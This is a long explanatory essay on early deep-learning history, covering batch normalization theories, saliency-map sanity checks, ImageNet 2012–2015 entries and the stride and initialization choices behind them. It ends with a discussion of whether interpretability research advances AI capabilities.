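Batch normalization seems to help in practice mainly because it allows higher learning rates. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Without normalization, they had to cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs instead of 165. When they trained the normalized network at the same low rate, it was no more accurate than the unnormalized one, and nearly all of its advantage appeared only at higher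 rates.

They then looked inside the network to see why the ordinary version could not use a high learning rate. During an update that ruined the network, activations in the later layers grew orders of magnitude larger than those in the earlier layers. Before any training, the ordinary network also predicted the same class for almost every image, so the gradients from different images pointed in the same direction and added up to a very large total. A single normalization layer at the end of the network allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and provided about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a related result from 2019, in which normalizing the final layer removed extreme sharpness in the loss but normalizing earlier layers did not.

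Bjorck and colleagues' explanation is closer to the concerns behind Xavier and He initialization than to covariate shift. Those methods choose starting weights that keep signals at a reasonable size, and batch normalization keeps correcting that size during training. Ioffe and Szegedy had also noted that doubling all the weights that feed a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient for those weights. So if too large a step makes the weights grow, later steps have less effect. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) treats this as an automatic adjustment of the learning rate.

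The smoothness account has limits too. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) point out that Santurkar's proofs cover one normalization layer, added at one moment in training. They analysed wide, fully connected networks with normalization in every layer and proved that gradients explode with depth at the start of training, contrary to Ioffe and Szegedy's conjecture that normalization would preserve the size of gradients from layer to layer. With ReLUs and large batches, the squared size of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 with each layer it passes back through. Changing the variance of the starting weights can't prevent this, because normalization cancels their scale. But the gradients became much more even after a single training step, which may be why moderately deep networks train well anyway.

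In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) constructed worst-case pairs of nearly identical input batches whose difference grows exponentially with depth. The weights in these networks cannot stretch a signal, so the growth comes entirely from the normalization. In one batch of each pair, some features are exact combinations of others, and in the other batch they deviate very slightly from those combinations. Random pairs of nearby batches did not show this growth. Batch normalization can therefore make a network smoother in the directions that training usually takes and still leave it extremely sensitive in a few others.

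Santurkar and colleagues' lemma that batch normalization puts the starting weights closer to a good solution is wrong. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, disproved it with one linear unit and three training examples. They started the unit at weights of (1, 3), which are optimal without normalization. The lemma implies that these weights are also optimal with normalization, but the gradient there is not zero. The paper's title is broader than the counterexample supports, since one example cannot show that normalization never helps a network start well. The lemma was a side result, and the measurements of smoothness don't depend on it.

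The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that reducing internal covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation", and *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) calls the optimization view dominant. I think the evidence against the covariate shift explanation is stronger than the evidence for any single replacement. Explanations based on smoother loss, controlled activations and self-adjusting step sizes all predict that a normalized network can use a higher learning rate, so the success of high rates doesn't favour one over the others. People building networks could use batch normalization without knowing why it worked, because the training curves clearly showed the speed-up.

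### Whether the pictures depend on the network

The ZFNet diagnosis came from pictures, so it depends on whether those pictures are accurate. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed that the deconvnet differs from ordinary back-propagation only in its rule at the ReLUs. They argued that gradients are the more general tool, since they can also be computed for class scores. The gradient of a class score with respect to the image gives a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

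Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two ReLU rules into a method called guided back-propagation. It blocks the signal if either the unit's forward sum or the backward signal is negative. The table shows what each method passes down through one ReLU:

| Forward sum | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
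| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, guided back-propagation gives the sharpest pictures and plain gradients give the noisiest. Only the plain gradient has a clear mathematical meaning, because the other two discard negative signals, which show what would lower the activation.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that the clear pictures produced by deconvnet and guided back-propagation reveal little about the network's decision. They gave a trained VGG network a photograph of a tabby cat and produced pictures for the winning class and for random classes. The plain gradient changed a great deal from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided back-propagation pictures hardly changed.

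Their explanation is that both methods partly redraw the input image. In a layer of random filters, about half respond positively to any given small patch of the image, and those filters slightly resemble the patch. Guided back-propagation adds up only these filters, so their random differences average out and the sum looks like the patch. Doing this everywhere reproduces the photograph, even though the network is untrained. The deconvnet doesn't use the signs of the forward sums, so in a random network without pooling it produces only noise. With max-pooling, the switches mostly point to positions where the forward sum was positive, so the deconvnet redraws the image too. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect match between switches and positive sums may cause the texture-like artifacts in deconvnet pictures.

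Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the same concern in two ways. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checks whether the picture changes. Plain gradients changed, but guided back-propagation produced almost the same picture however much of the network they randomized. In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its pictures with those of a properly trained network. Guided back-propagation still marked most of the handwritten digit as relevant, although the digit's shape had nothing to do with its label. The pictures also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Someone debugging a network with such pictures could easily read a sensible explanation into them.

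Adebayo and colleagues do not describe testing the deconvnet, but they cite a similar result for it by Nie and colleagues. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in reply that the outcome of their tests depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, any method that responds to edges will outline that object, whatever the network has learned. Guided back-propagation passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different picture for a random network.

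### Whether this undermines the ZFNet diagnosis

These findings have limited bearing on the ZFNet diagnosis. Zeiler and Fergus saw the gap in frequencies and the dead features by displaying the first-layer weights directly, and needed a deconvnet only to see the aliasing in the second layer. For that, they started from single second-layer units and looked for a repeating pattern. The later tests mostly start from a class score, many layers up, and check whether the picture explains the network's decision.

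Springenberg and colleagues give a reason to trust pictures of lower layers more than pictures of higher ones. A unit near the input responds to one fairly specific pattern, so they could reconstruct the patterns for the first three layers of their network without an input image. Units in higher layers respond to many different patterns, and the deconvnet failed on those layers without switches from a real image.

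The theory of image redrawing also applies poorly to AlexNet's lower layers. According to Nie and colleagues, the number of filters that guarantees an accurate copy grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. They estimate that around a thousand filters are enough for 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, which have 27 weights each. AlexNet's first-layer filters have 363 weights each, so the same rule would require over 13,000 filters, and AlexNet has 96. Fewer filters might still be enough, and the rule is for random filters, while AlexNet's are trained. But the gap suggests that a second-layer deconvnet picture depends heavily on the particular filters, as Zeiler and Fergus assumed.

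The artifacts are harder to defend as evidence of a problem in the network, because the deconvnet can produce its own repeating textures through imperfect switches and the four-pixel spacing of the reversed filters. Changing the stride to 2 would remove that spacing from the pictures even if aliasing had never harmed the network. One test would be to make the same pictures for an AlexNet with random weights. If the artifacts appeared there too, they would come from the stride and the method, not from anything the second layer had learned.

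### First-layer strides in other networks

If a stride of 4 in the first layer is a fault, it should hurt other networks too. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Ken Chatfield and colleagues at Oxford trained two networks with the same procedure. The fast one, CNN-F, resembles AlexNet and has 11-by-11 filters at stride 4. The medium one, CNN-M, resembles ZFNet and has 7-by-7 filters at stride 2. On the ImageNet validation images, CNN-F had a top-5 error of 16.7% and CNN-M had 13.7%.

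The three-point gap isn't clear support for the diagnosis, because CNN-M is also wider than CNN-F and the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of the new stride. CNN-M has 96 first-layer filters instead of 64, and 512 feature maps instead of 256 in each of layers 3 to 5. Counted the same way as for AlexNet and ZFNet, CNN-F uses about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per image and CNN-M about 1.7 billion. Zeiler had already found, using a wider network with the old first layer, that extra feature maps can lower the error by about as much as the new stride.

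Springenberg and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the small images of CIFAR-10. Their simplest network applied its first layer at stride 1, then shrank the result by max-pooling. They removed the pooling and raised the stride of the preceding layer to 2. This kept the number of weights and the size of the later grids the same but skipped the positions in between. The error rose from 12.47% to 13.46%, and the same change raised it by 0.78 and 0.45 points in two other designs. Skipping positions therefore reduced accuracy, but only modestly. When they instead replaced each pooling layer with an additional convolution at stride 2, the networks did as well as those with the same number of convolutional layers plus pooling.

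They also trained an ImageNet network that kept AlexNet's 11-by-11 filters and stride of 4. It had a sixth of AlexNet's weights and a similar top-1 error, 41.2% compared with AlexNet's 40.7%. The usual striped edge detectors appeared only in its third layer, not its first. This evidently did not prevent a competitive result, though someone who judged the network by its first-layer filters would probably have called it faulty. The two networks differ in too many ways to measure the effect of the stride.

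The clearest counterexample is ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network built by modernizing a ResNet one step at a time. The ResNet began with 7-by-7 filters at stride 2, followed by pooling that halved the grid again. One of the changes replaced both with non-overlapping 4-by-4 filters at stride 4. The old and new versions shrank the grid by the same total amount, just as AlexNet and ZFNet matched each other over their first layers, but the new version did it in a single step. Accuracy on ImageNet did not drop, going from 79.4% to 79.5%.

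This is possible partly because the first layer has enough outputs to hold all the detail in the image. At stride 4, a single feature map cannot represent fine patterns without aliasing. But AlexNet's first layer computes 96 activations for each 4-by-4 block of a colour image, which contains only 48 numbers, and the next layer can combine the maps to recover the detail. Whether a network learns to do this depends on its filters and its training. The ConvNeXt team trained for 300 epochs with a modern update rule and heavily varied images, while Krizhevsky trained AlexNet for about 90 epochs.

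The stride diagnosis was therefore probably too general. Zeiler and Fergus found a problem with AlexNet as it was trained in 2012, and their change helped, but this did not show that a stride of 4 discards information that a network needs.

### When the expected fix does not help

The leaky ReLU was based on a plausible diagnosis, that dead units were hindering training, but preventing them made little difference. An ordinary ReLU is dead if the weighted sum of its inputs is negative for every training example, because its weights then get no gradient and never recover. In 2013, Andrew Maas, Awni Hannun and Andrew Ng at Stanford gave the negative side a slope of 0.01 so that every unit always gets some gradient. Their speech recognition networks performed almost the same with this change as with the ordinary ReLU, and Kaiming He and colleagues later described its effect on accuracy as negligible.

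The likely reason is that a ReLU which is off for one example is usually on for others, so it still receives gradients over a batch. A zero gradient on a single example therefore does little harm. Springenberg and colleagues still used the leaky version in a large CIFAR-10 network because it sped up training. The parametric ReLU lowered the ImageNet error, but its learned slopes in the first layer were far steeper than needed to keep a unit alive, so the gain probably came from the information in the negative responses.

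In late 2015, the ResNet paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by Kaiming He and colleagues, ruled out vanishing gradients, the natural suspect after the work on initialization, as the reason a deeper plain network did worse than a shallower one. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was higher too, so overfitting was not the cause. Both networks used batch normalization, which kept the forward signals from dying out, and the team found that the back-propagated gradients had healthy norms. Training three times as long did not solve the problem either. The team could only conjecture that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

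"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" based its solution on a thought experiment. A 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged, so if it trains to a higher error, gradient descent must have trouble finding even that solution. Residual connections make it easy to find because they add each layer's input to its output, so a layer only has to output zero to pass its input through. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for an 18-layer network that also had them.

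The theory of Yang and colleagues complicates the gradient check a little. It predicts that in a 34-layer fully connected ReLU network with batch normalization, the gradient at the start of training is almost 700 times larger at the bottom than at the top. But Kaiming He and colleagues used convolutional layers, and the imbalance largely disappears after one training step, so a check during training could still have found healthy norms. The norm also measures only a gradient's size, so it can look normal even if the gradient's direction becomes outdated within a single step. Santurkar and colleagues later measured this kind of fault in networks without normalization.

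## What the ImageNet competition record shows about the fixes, 2012 to 2015

The researchers who tested initialization rules, strides and normalization layers mostly chose experiments that suited the fix they were studying. Entrants in the ImageNet competition only wanted the lowest error, so they had reason to adopt any fix they thought would help. They all predicted the same hidden labels, and most published a short description of their methods. Between 2012 and 2015, the winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% to 3.6%.

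### AlexNet's starting weights

AlexNet won in 2012 under the team name SuperVision. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo that used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. In the description that ImageNet published with the results, the AlexNet team said that "non-saturating neurons" and an efficient program for graphics cards made training faster, and that dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced overfitting.

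The AlexNet team did not use Xavier initialization, although it had been published two years earlier. They drew every weight with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the forward condition that He and colleagues later derived, the standard deviation should have been between about 0.015 and 0.07, depending on the layer, so the weights were too small in every layer. The network could still learn, partly because it had only eight layers and partly because the raw pixel values were large, which made up for the small weights in the first layer. The team also set the biases to 1 in several layers so that most ReLUs there would start with a positive input and pass back a gradient, which sped up the early stages of training.

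### How ReLU dealt with saturation

The non-saturating neurons were ReLUs, whose slope is 1 for any positive sum. Large positive sums therefore no longer put units on a flat part of the curve, as they had in the 2010 tanh networks. Badly scaled weights could still shrink the gradient.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, tested whether ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs hurts training. They compared ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version whose slope is never zero. Without pre-training, softplus did worse on all four image sets they tried, with an error of 1.77% on MNIST against 1.43% for ReLU. They suggested that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active, and that learning may even be easier when the error is attributed to fewer units.

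ReLU also beat tanh on all four sets without pre-training. On the largest set, which has distorted handwritten characters in 62 classes, the error was 32.6% with ReLU and 36.5% with tanh. Pre-training still helped the ReLU network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on the two larger sets. ReLU was a more practical way to drop pre-training than a better range for the starting weights, because it required changing only the activation function.

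### Whether ReLU came from the saturation study

There is some case for saying that it did. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio wrote the 2010 saturation study, then wrote the 2011 paper with a third researcher. The later paper cites the study and continues their search for ways to train deep networks without pre-training. They had already reported in the study's abstract that an activation function that saturates less can often be beneficial, although they meant softsign.

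But Glorot and colleagues begin the 2011 paper with neuroscience, citing estimates that only 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at a time and noting that neurons in the cortex rarely fire at their maximum rate. A ReLU network imitates both properties, since about half its units output exactly zero at the start of training and the rest have no maximum output. Glorot and colleagues also expected sparse activations to separate the causes of variation in the data more cleanly.

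They were not the first to use ReLU, either. Rectifiers had appeared in recurrent networks in the 1990s, and Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton had used them in a kind of generative model in Toronto in 2010. Nair and Hinton arrived at ReLU by adding up many copies of a sigmoid unit with steadily shifted biases. The sum is close to softplus, which ReLU approximates with less computation.

ReLU also fits the 2010 diagnosis poorly. Glorot and Bengio had blamed the sigmoid's nonzero mean, but a ReLU's mean is not zero either. If early training pushes the top layer's activations towards zero, as they supposed, a ReLU there blocks the gradient completely. In 2011 Glorot and colleagues tried to correct the mean by multiplying the outputs of half the units by −1, so that positive and negative outputs would cancel on average across a layer. AlexNet trained well without this correction.

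Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Nair and Hinton for the ReLU, but neither of the Montreal papers. They argued for it on speed, reporting that a four-layer convolutional network reached a training error of 25% on CIFAR-10 six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. Researchers had known since the 1990s that saturation slows learning, so they already had reason to want a function that avoids it before the 2010 curves appeared. The saturation study probably encouraged the Montreal group's work on ReLU, but there is little sign that it influenced AlexNet.

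### Visualization in the 2013 competition

Most of the 24 teams in 2013 used convolutional networks, many of them close copies of AlexNet. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists Clarifai first with a top-5 error of 11.7%, or 11.2% with an extra network trained on outside data. A team from the National University of Singapore had 13.0%, ZF 13.5%, the independent consultant Andrew Howard 13.6%, OverFeat 14.2% and VGG 15.2%.

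Matthew Zeiler was the only member of the team from his company, Clarifai, and he also entered jointly with Rob Fergus as ZF. For Clarifai, he wrote that a visualization technique based on deconvnets had made it clearer "what makes the model perform", and that this helped him choose a powerful architecture. The ZF description makes the weaker claim that visualization assisted the choice of architectures. The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, also write that Clarifai chose its architectures with the visualization technique, but they seem to be repeating the team's account, so this is not independent confirmation.

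Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.5%, one percentage point below ZF's combination of five. The two descriptions of training are nearly identical. Both teams resized the images to 256 pixels, took random 224-pixel crops, flipped some of them and used dropout, and both trained each network on one graphics card for more than a week. The architecture is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, which gives Zeiler's account some support. But he doesn't say what he saw in the pictures or what he changed because of it. The description says that Clarifai's network had 65 million parameters, slightly more than AlexNet's 60 million, but gives no filter sizes, strides or layer widths. Without these details, readers can't check the diagnosis behind the winning entry as they can the one behind ZFNet.

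ZF's competition entry also had a lower error rate than the 14.8% in the ZFNet paper. Five networks of the same size gave 14.1%, and five with four different architectures gave 13.5%, so at least some of its result came from combining varied networks.

### Other ways to gain in the same year

Howard got 44 more of the 100,000 test images wrong than ZF did, and he didn't credit visualization for his results. He trained on the edges of each photograph, which AlexNet's training had cropped away, and this gave him more ways to shift an image. He also varied the colours more, and the extra variety let him train larger networks without overfitting. At test time he averaged predictions over many shifted and rescaled copies of each image. He also fine-tuned some of his networks on higher-resolution images, because these networks made different mistakes from the others and so improved the combined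 predictions.

The OverFeat team, from New York University and again including Fergus, improved its results by testing more views of each photograph. AlexNet had averaged its predictions over ten fixed crops. OverFeat ran its network across the whole image at several sizes and combined the predictions. A convolutional network can do this efficiently because neighbouring views share most of their computation. One network had an error of 15.7%, and seven together had 14.2%.

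The University of Amsterdam and its company Euvision came close to that with networks they described as compatible with AlexNet. These had 76 million parameters and trained for 300 epochs, more than three times as long as AlexNet. Several of them combined reached 14.3% error, about two points better than AlexNet's entry. Longer training and a somewhat larger network therefore helped considerably, at least in combination.

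Size alone did not lower the error rate. A team from Microsoft Research in Asia and several Chinese universities experimented with networks of up to about 120 million parameters. Its entry labelled "very large" had an error of 21.7%, compared with 19.2% for the Berkeley team's careful reproduction of a single AlexNet.

In 2013, VGG used an inspection method as part of its system for locating objects. It computed the gradient-based saliency maps that Simonyan and colleagues had introduced, then drew a box around the pixels that most affected the predicted class's score. Its localization error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for OverFeat, which trained its network to predict boxes directly.

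Two entries from 2014 allow a rough comparison between ZFNet's architecture and Howard's methods. Liu Liu entered an open-source copy of ZFNet, which had an error of 16.0%, almost the same as the best single network in the ZFNet paper. A University of Queensland team entered what it called a "single ZF net", trained and tested with Howard's multiple scales, views and transformations, and ImageNet reported its error as 12.4%. The 3.7-point difference is more than twice the 1.6 points by which ZFNet had improved on the copy of AlexNet. Howard's methods may not account for all of the difference, because the team also cited *Return of the Devil in the Details* as a model for its design, and its network may have been wider as a result.

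### Depth in 2014

The winning error nearly halved in 2014. GoogLeNet, from Google, won with 6.7%, followed by VGG with 7.3%, a Microsoft team under Kaiming He with 8.1%, and Howard, also with 8.1%. None of these entrants credited visualization for their results.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports tests of the VGG networks, which differed mainly in depth. They used 3-by-3 filters throughout, because two such layers in a row cover a 5-by-5 area and three cover 7 by 7, with fewer weights and more activation functions than a single layer with larger filters. With training images of one size, the top-5 error fell from 10.4% with 11 layers to 9.9% with 13 and 8.8% with 16, but was 9.0% with 19. Varying the size of the training images lowered the 19-layer network's error to 8.0%, and also testing it at several image sizes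 lowered it to 7.5%, so varying image size helped about as much as adding layers.

The starting weights also began to matter as networks got deeper. Simonyan and Zisserman wrote that bad initialization can stall learning because gradients are unstable in deep networks. To avoid this, they first trained their 11-layer network from random weights. They then copied its first four convolutional layers and its three fully connected layers into each deeper network, and set only the weights of the layers in between randomly. The copied weights could still change during training.

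Simonyan and Zisserman give the variance of their random initial weights as 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. He and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.01 when they calculated how much the gradients would shrink. If the published figure is right, signals would have grown instead. A layer with 512 incoming maps and 3-by-3 filters would multiply the signal's variance by ½ × 9 × 512 × 0.01, or about 23. The published figure may be a slip, but either value is badly wrong for a deep network.

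After submitting the paper, the VGG team found that they could train the deep networks without the preliminary training run by using Glorot and Bengio's initialization. This is good evidence that the 2010 rule solved a problem that a leading team had, although the team reached second place without it. They do not report that the rule lowered the error.

VGG's experiments also suggest that a gain a team measures on its own network may not carry over to others. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported that the layer that damps strong responses cut their error by 1.2 points. When Simonyan and Zisserman added it to their 11-layer network, the error rose from 10.4% to 10.5%, so they left it out of the deeper ones.

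GoogLeNet had 22 layers. Each of its modules applies filters of different sizes to the same input in parallel, and 1-by-1 filters first reduce the number of feature maps. For example, going from 192 maps to 32 with 5-by-5 filters takes 153,600 multiplications at each position. Reducing the 192 maps to 16 first cuts the total to 15,872. The Google team wrote in their entry description on ImageNet's site that these reductions let them make the network deeper and wider with little extra computation. They said the design was based on multi-scale processing and the Hebbian principle, the idea from neuroscience that neurons that fire together become connected.

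GoogLeNet's designers were also concerned about vanishing gradients, the problem that the initialization rules addressed. During training, they attached two extra classifiers to layers in the middle of the network, so that the lower layers would receive a gradient from nearby as well as from the distant output. They justified this by the network's depth, not by measurements. They later found that the extra classifiers lowered the error by only about half a point, and that one worked as well as two.

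The clearest trace of ZFNet in later winners is the first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman noted that the best 2013 entries had used smaller filters and a smaller stride there, and they went further, using 3-by-3 filters at stride 1. GoogLeNet and ResNet both began with 7-by-7 filters at stride 2, the same as ZFNet. Neither team published a comparison with AlexNet's stride of 4, so the fact that the change became standard is little evidence of how much it helped.

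### ResNet in 2015

ResNet won in 2015 with an error of 3.57%, using a combination of six networks, the deepest of which had 152 layers. The networks were trained from random weights with He initialization and batch normalization. ResNet was the first winner known to have used an initialization rule descended from the 2010 derivation. He and colleagues had earlier reported an error of 4.94% in a paper, but that result was not a competition entry.

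In the introduction to its paper, the ResNet team writes that normalized initialization and normalization layers had largely solved the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients, letting networks with tens of layers start to converge. It cites Glorot and Bengio among others. Initialization was therefore a precondition for ResNet's result, but the paper credits residual connections with the gain from going deeper still. It is also hard to say how much ResNet needed He initialization in particular, because batch normalization corrects the size of the signals whatever the scale of the weights.

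### What the standings cannot separate

The table lists the starting weights and the reasons for success that the teams gave, in their entry descriptions or related papers.

| Entry | Top-5 error | Starting weights | Visualization used in design | Main source of the gain, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4% | Standard deviation of 0.01 | None reported | Large network, ReLU, graphics cards, dropout |
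| Clarifai, 2013 | 11.7% | Not stated | Yes | Architecture chosen with visualization, several networks combined |
| ZF, 2013 | 13.5% | Scale of 0.01 in the ZFNet paper | Yes, as an aid | Varied architectures combined |
| Howard, 2013 | 13.6% | Not stated | None reported | More image transformations, several resolutions |
| OverFeat, 2013 | 14.2% | Standard deviation of 0.01 | None reported | Sliding windows at several scales |
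| VGG, 2013 | 15.2% | Not stated | None reported | Convolutional network combined with hand-designed features |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 6.7% | Not stated | None reported | Deeper and wider network at little extra cost |
| VGG, 2014 | 7.3% | Some layers copied from an 11-layer network | None reported | Depth |
| ResNet, 2015 | 3.6% | He initialization | None reported | Residual connections, which made much greater depth useful |

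The winning error rate fell by 12.9 percentage points from 2012 to 2015. Of that drop, 4.7 points (36%) came in 2013, the only year in which the winner credited visualization. That share is a generous upper limit on what visualization contributed directly, because Clarifai also combined several networks and may have differed from AlexNet in ways unrelated to visualization. The improvement relative to the previous winner was smallest in 2013, when the error rate fell by 29%, compared with 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015.

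Both entries that credit visualization had Zeiler on the team, so they show one researcher succeeding with his own tool, not that other teams could have had the same success with it. The descriptions are also short, and the people who wrote them had a method or a company to promote. Other teams may have found bugs by looking at activations and not thought them worth reporting.

The competition's error bars can't show which of a dozen differences between two entries made one of them better. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test images, so they reflect chance in the choice of test images but not in the training runs. At the 99.9% level, each year's winner was clearly ahead of the runner-up, but ZF's interval, 13.1% to 13.9%, overlaps almost completely with Howard's.

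The organisers came close to a controlled comparison for object detection, where the training set had grown between 2013 and 2014. Amsterdam's 2013 system scored an average precision of 22.6 when trained on the old data and 26.3 when trained on the new data, where higher is better. The team's improved 2014 system, also trained on the new data, scored 32.0. About 4 points therefore came from data and 6 from changes to the method. Nobody made the equivalent comparison for the classification winners, for example by retraining AlexNet's 2012 entry with Xavier initialisation, or by using Clarifai's training procedure on AlexNet's original layers.

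## What the cases are used to argue about interpretability and AI capabilities

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. Many of them want to make AI safer, but some worry that their work also helps build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. The early cases are relevant to this worry because if looking inside networks improved them in the 2010s, it could do so again.

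### Why safety researchers worry

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop advancing AI until they understand it better. He suggested they instead study how current systems work, alongside others who promise not to use their insights to build stronger ones. A reader replied that studying AI systems is hard to separate from advancing them, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. The reader added that developers in fields such as computer graphics rely on detailed debugging tools.

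*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about a language model design called H3, argues that the risk is a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research. It also acknowledges that secrecy would have major drawbacks, since publishing drives science and safe AI probably requires excellent interpretability. In the comments, one reader expected the harm to outweigh the benefit because improving capabilities is easier than making AI safe and more people work on capabilities. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, while the first workable solution to a safety problem could help a lot.

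Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted concrete steps for improving their models. Olah concluded that interpretability research would progress much faster once it could offer such steps, but that it would then also advance AI capabilities. He writes that researchers at Anthropic weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities.

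Some researchers think the past record offers little reassurance either way, because interpretability tools have been too weak to matter. They argue that a tool too weak to improve a model is also too weak to make it safe. For example, someone who could read off how the Go program AlphaGo chooses its moves, well enough to rewrite it by hand without a neural network, would probably also know how to build a stronger player.

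### The bitter lesson

The usual reason for expecting interpretability to have little effect on capabilities comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to program in a human understanding of chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His explanation is that built-in knowledge helps during one research project, but it complicates the method and makes it worse at using the extra computation that becomes available later as computation gets cheaper.

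Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, connected Sutton's lesson to interpretability in a comment on the H3 post. He wrote that the lesson applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks. Another reader asked which structures had survived, apart from attention. The reply listed residual connections, better positional encodings and layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each word separately. These are major exceptions, since today's large language models generally use all of them.

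Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that changes based on interpretability don't have to be highly customized. His example is positional encodings, which give a transformer information about word order. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions, so it had none for later positions, and adding more vectors would only have raised the limit. Potts writes that researchers found better schemes by carefully studying transformers and their learned representations, and that these schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible.

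The most widely used scheme, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. With a rotation of 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. The difference is 30 degrees, the same as for positions 107 and 104, so the attention score depends on the distance between two words rather than their absolute positions. The rule contains no knowledge of grammar or the world, which supports Potts's claim about generality. It gives less support to his claim about interpretability, because its inventors derived it mainly by algebra from the requirement that only distance should matter.

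Xavier and He initialization have the same strengths and weaknesses as examples. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton warns against building in knowledge of a subject, such as chess strategy or the human vocal tract. The initialization rules use only facts about how signals pass through layers, and they apply equally to digits, photographs and text. They also let researchers use more computation by training deeper networks, as Sutton recommends, so it would be odd to count them among the methods he criticizes.

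This objection applies more strongly to ZFNet. Zeiler and Fergus chose a filter width and stride to suit one network and one image size, and a search over those settings or more compute could have brought a similar gain.

Sutton is unsure how well his lesson describes language models. In lecture slides, Rogers (2026) quotes him from a September 2025 podcast, where he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of his lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge through their training text. Rogers asks why developers still work so hard to choose the mixture of training data if more computation is the solution.

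### The demand for one decisive example

In a comment on Soares's post, another reader challenged the claim about debugging tools and asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (another name for interpretability) had decisively influenced. To judge whether a line of research mainly helps safety, the reader wanted to measure a model's general performance and its performance on a safety task and see which the research improves, rather than rely on intuition. Dan H, apparently the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, likewise writes elsewhere that transparency "hasn't affected general capabilities" so far.

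Clarifai's win in the 2013 ImageNet competition is the closest the 2010s came to a clear example of interpretability improving capabilities, but Zeiler published too little about it to show how decisive the visualizations were. Xavier initialization made training easier for the VGG team, but the team had already come second in the 2014 competition without it. Batch normalization probably had a larger effect than either, but the diagnosis behind it, internal covariate shift, was probably wrong.

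"Decisively" sets a high standard that few of the conventional changes could meet either, because most improvements to the winning networks were introduced together. Residual connections could meet it because the ResNet team tested them separately, which nobody did for ZFNet's new first layer.

Chan makes a broader claim about the past in his comment. He knew of earlier cases in which researchers credited interpretability for an improvement, but he wrote that none had contributed to state-of-the-art models, as far as he knew, and that none had led to a real advance, especially one that persisted as models grew. Potts lists Zeiler and Fergus among the "many clear cases" of success and says they used their method to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. That description is fair if "state-of-the-art" means a better single network than AlexNet, but too generous if it means the best system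 of 2013, since the ZF entry came third.

Olah gives a practical reason why examples are rare. In a 2019 forum discussion, he called ordinary trial and error and automated searches for network designs "formidable competitors" to design based on understanding. A typical experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information about whether the loss went up or down. Understanding the trained network could in principle provide far more.

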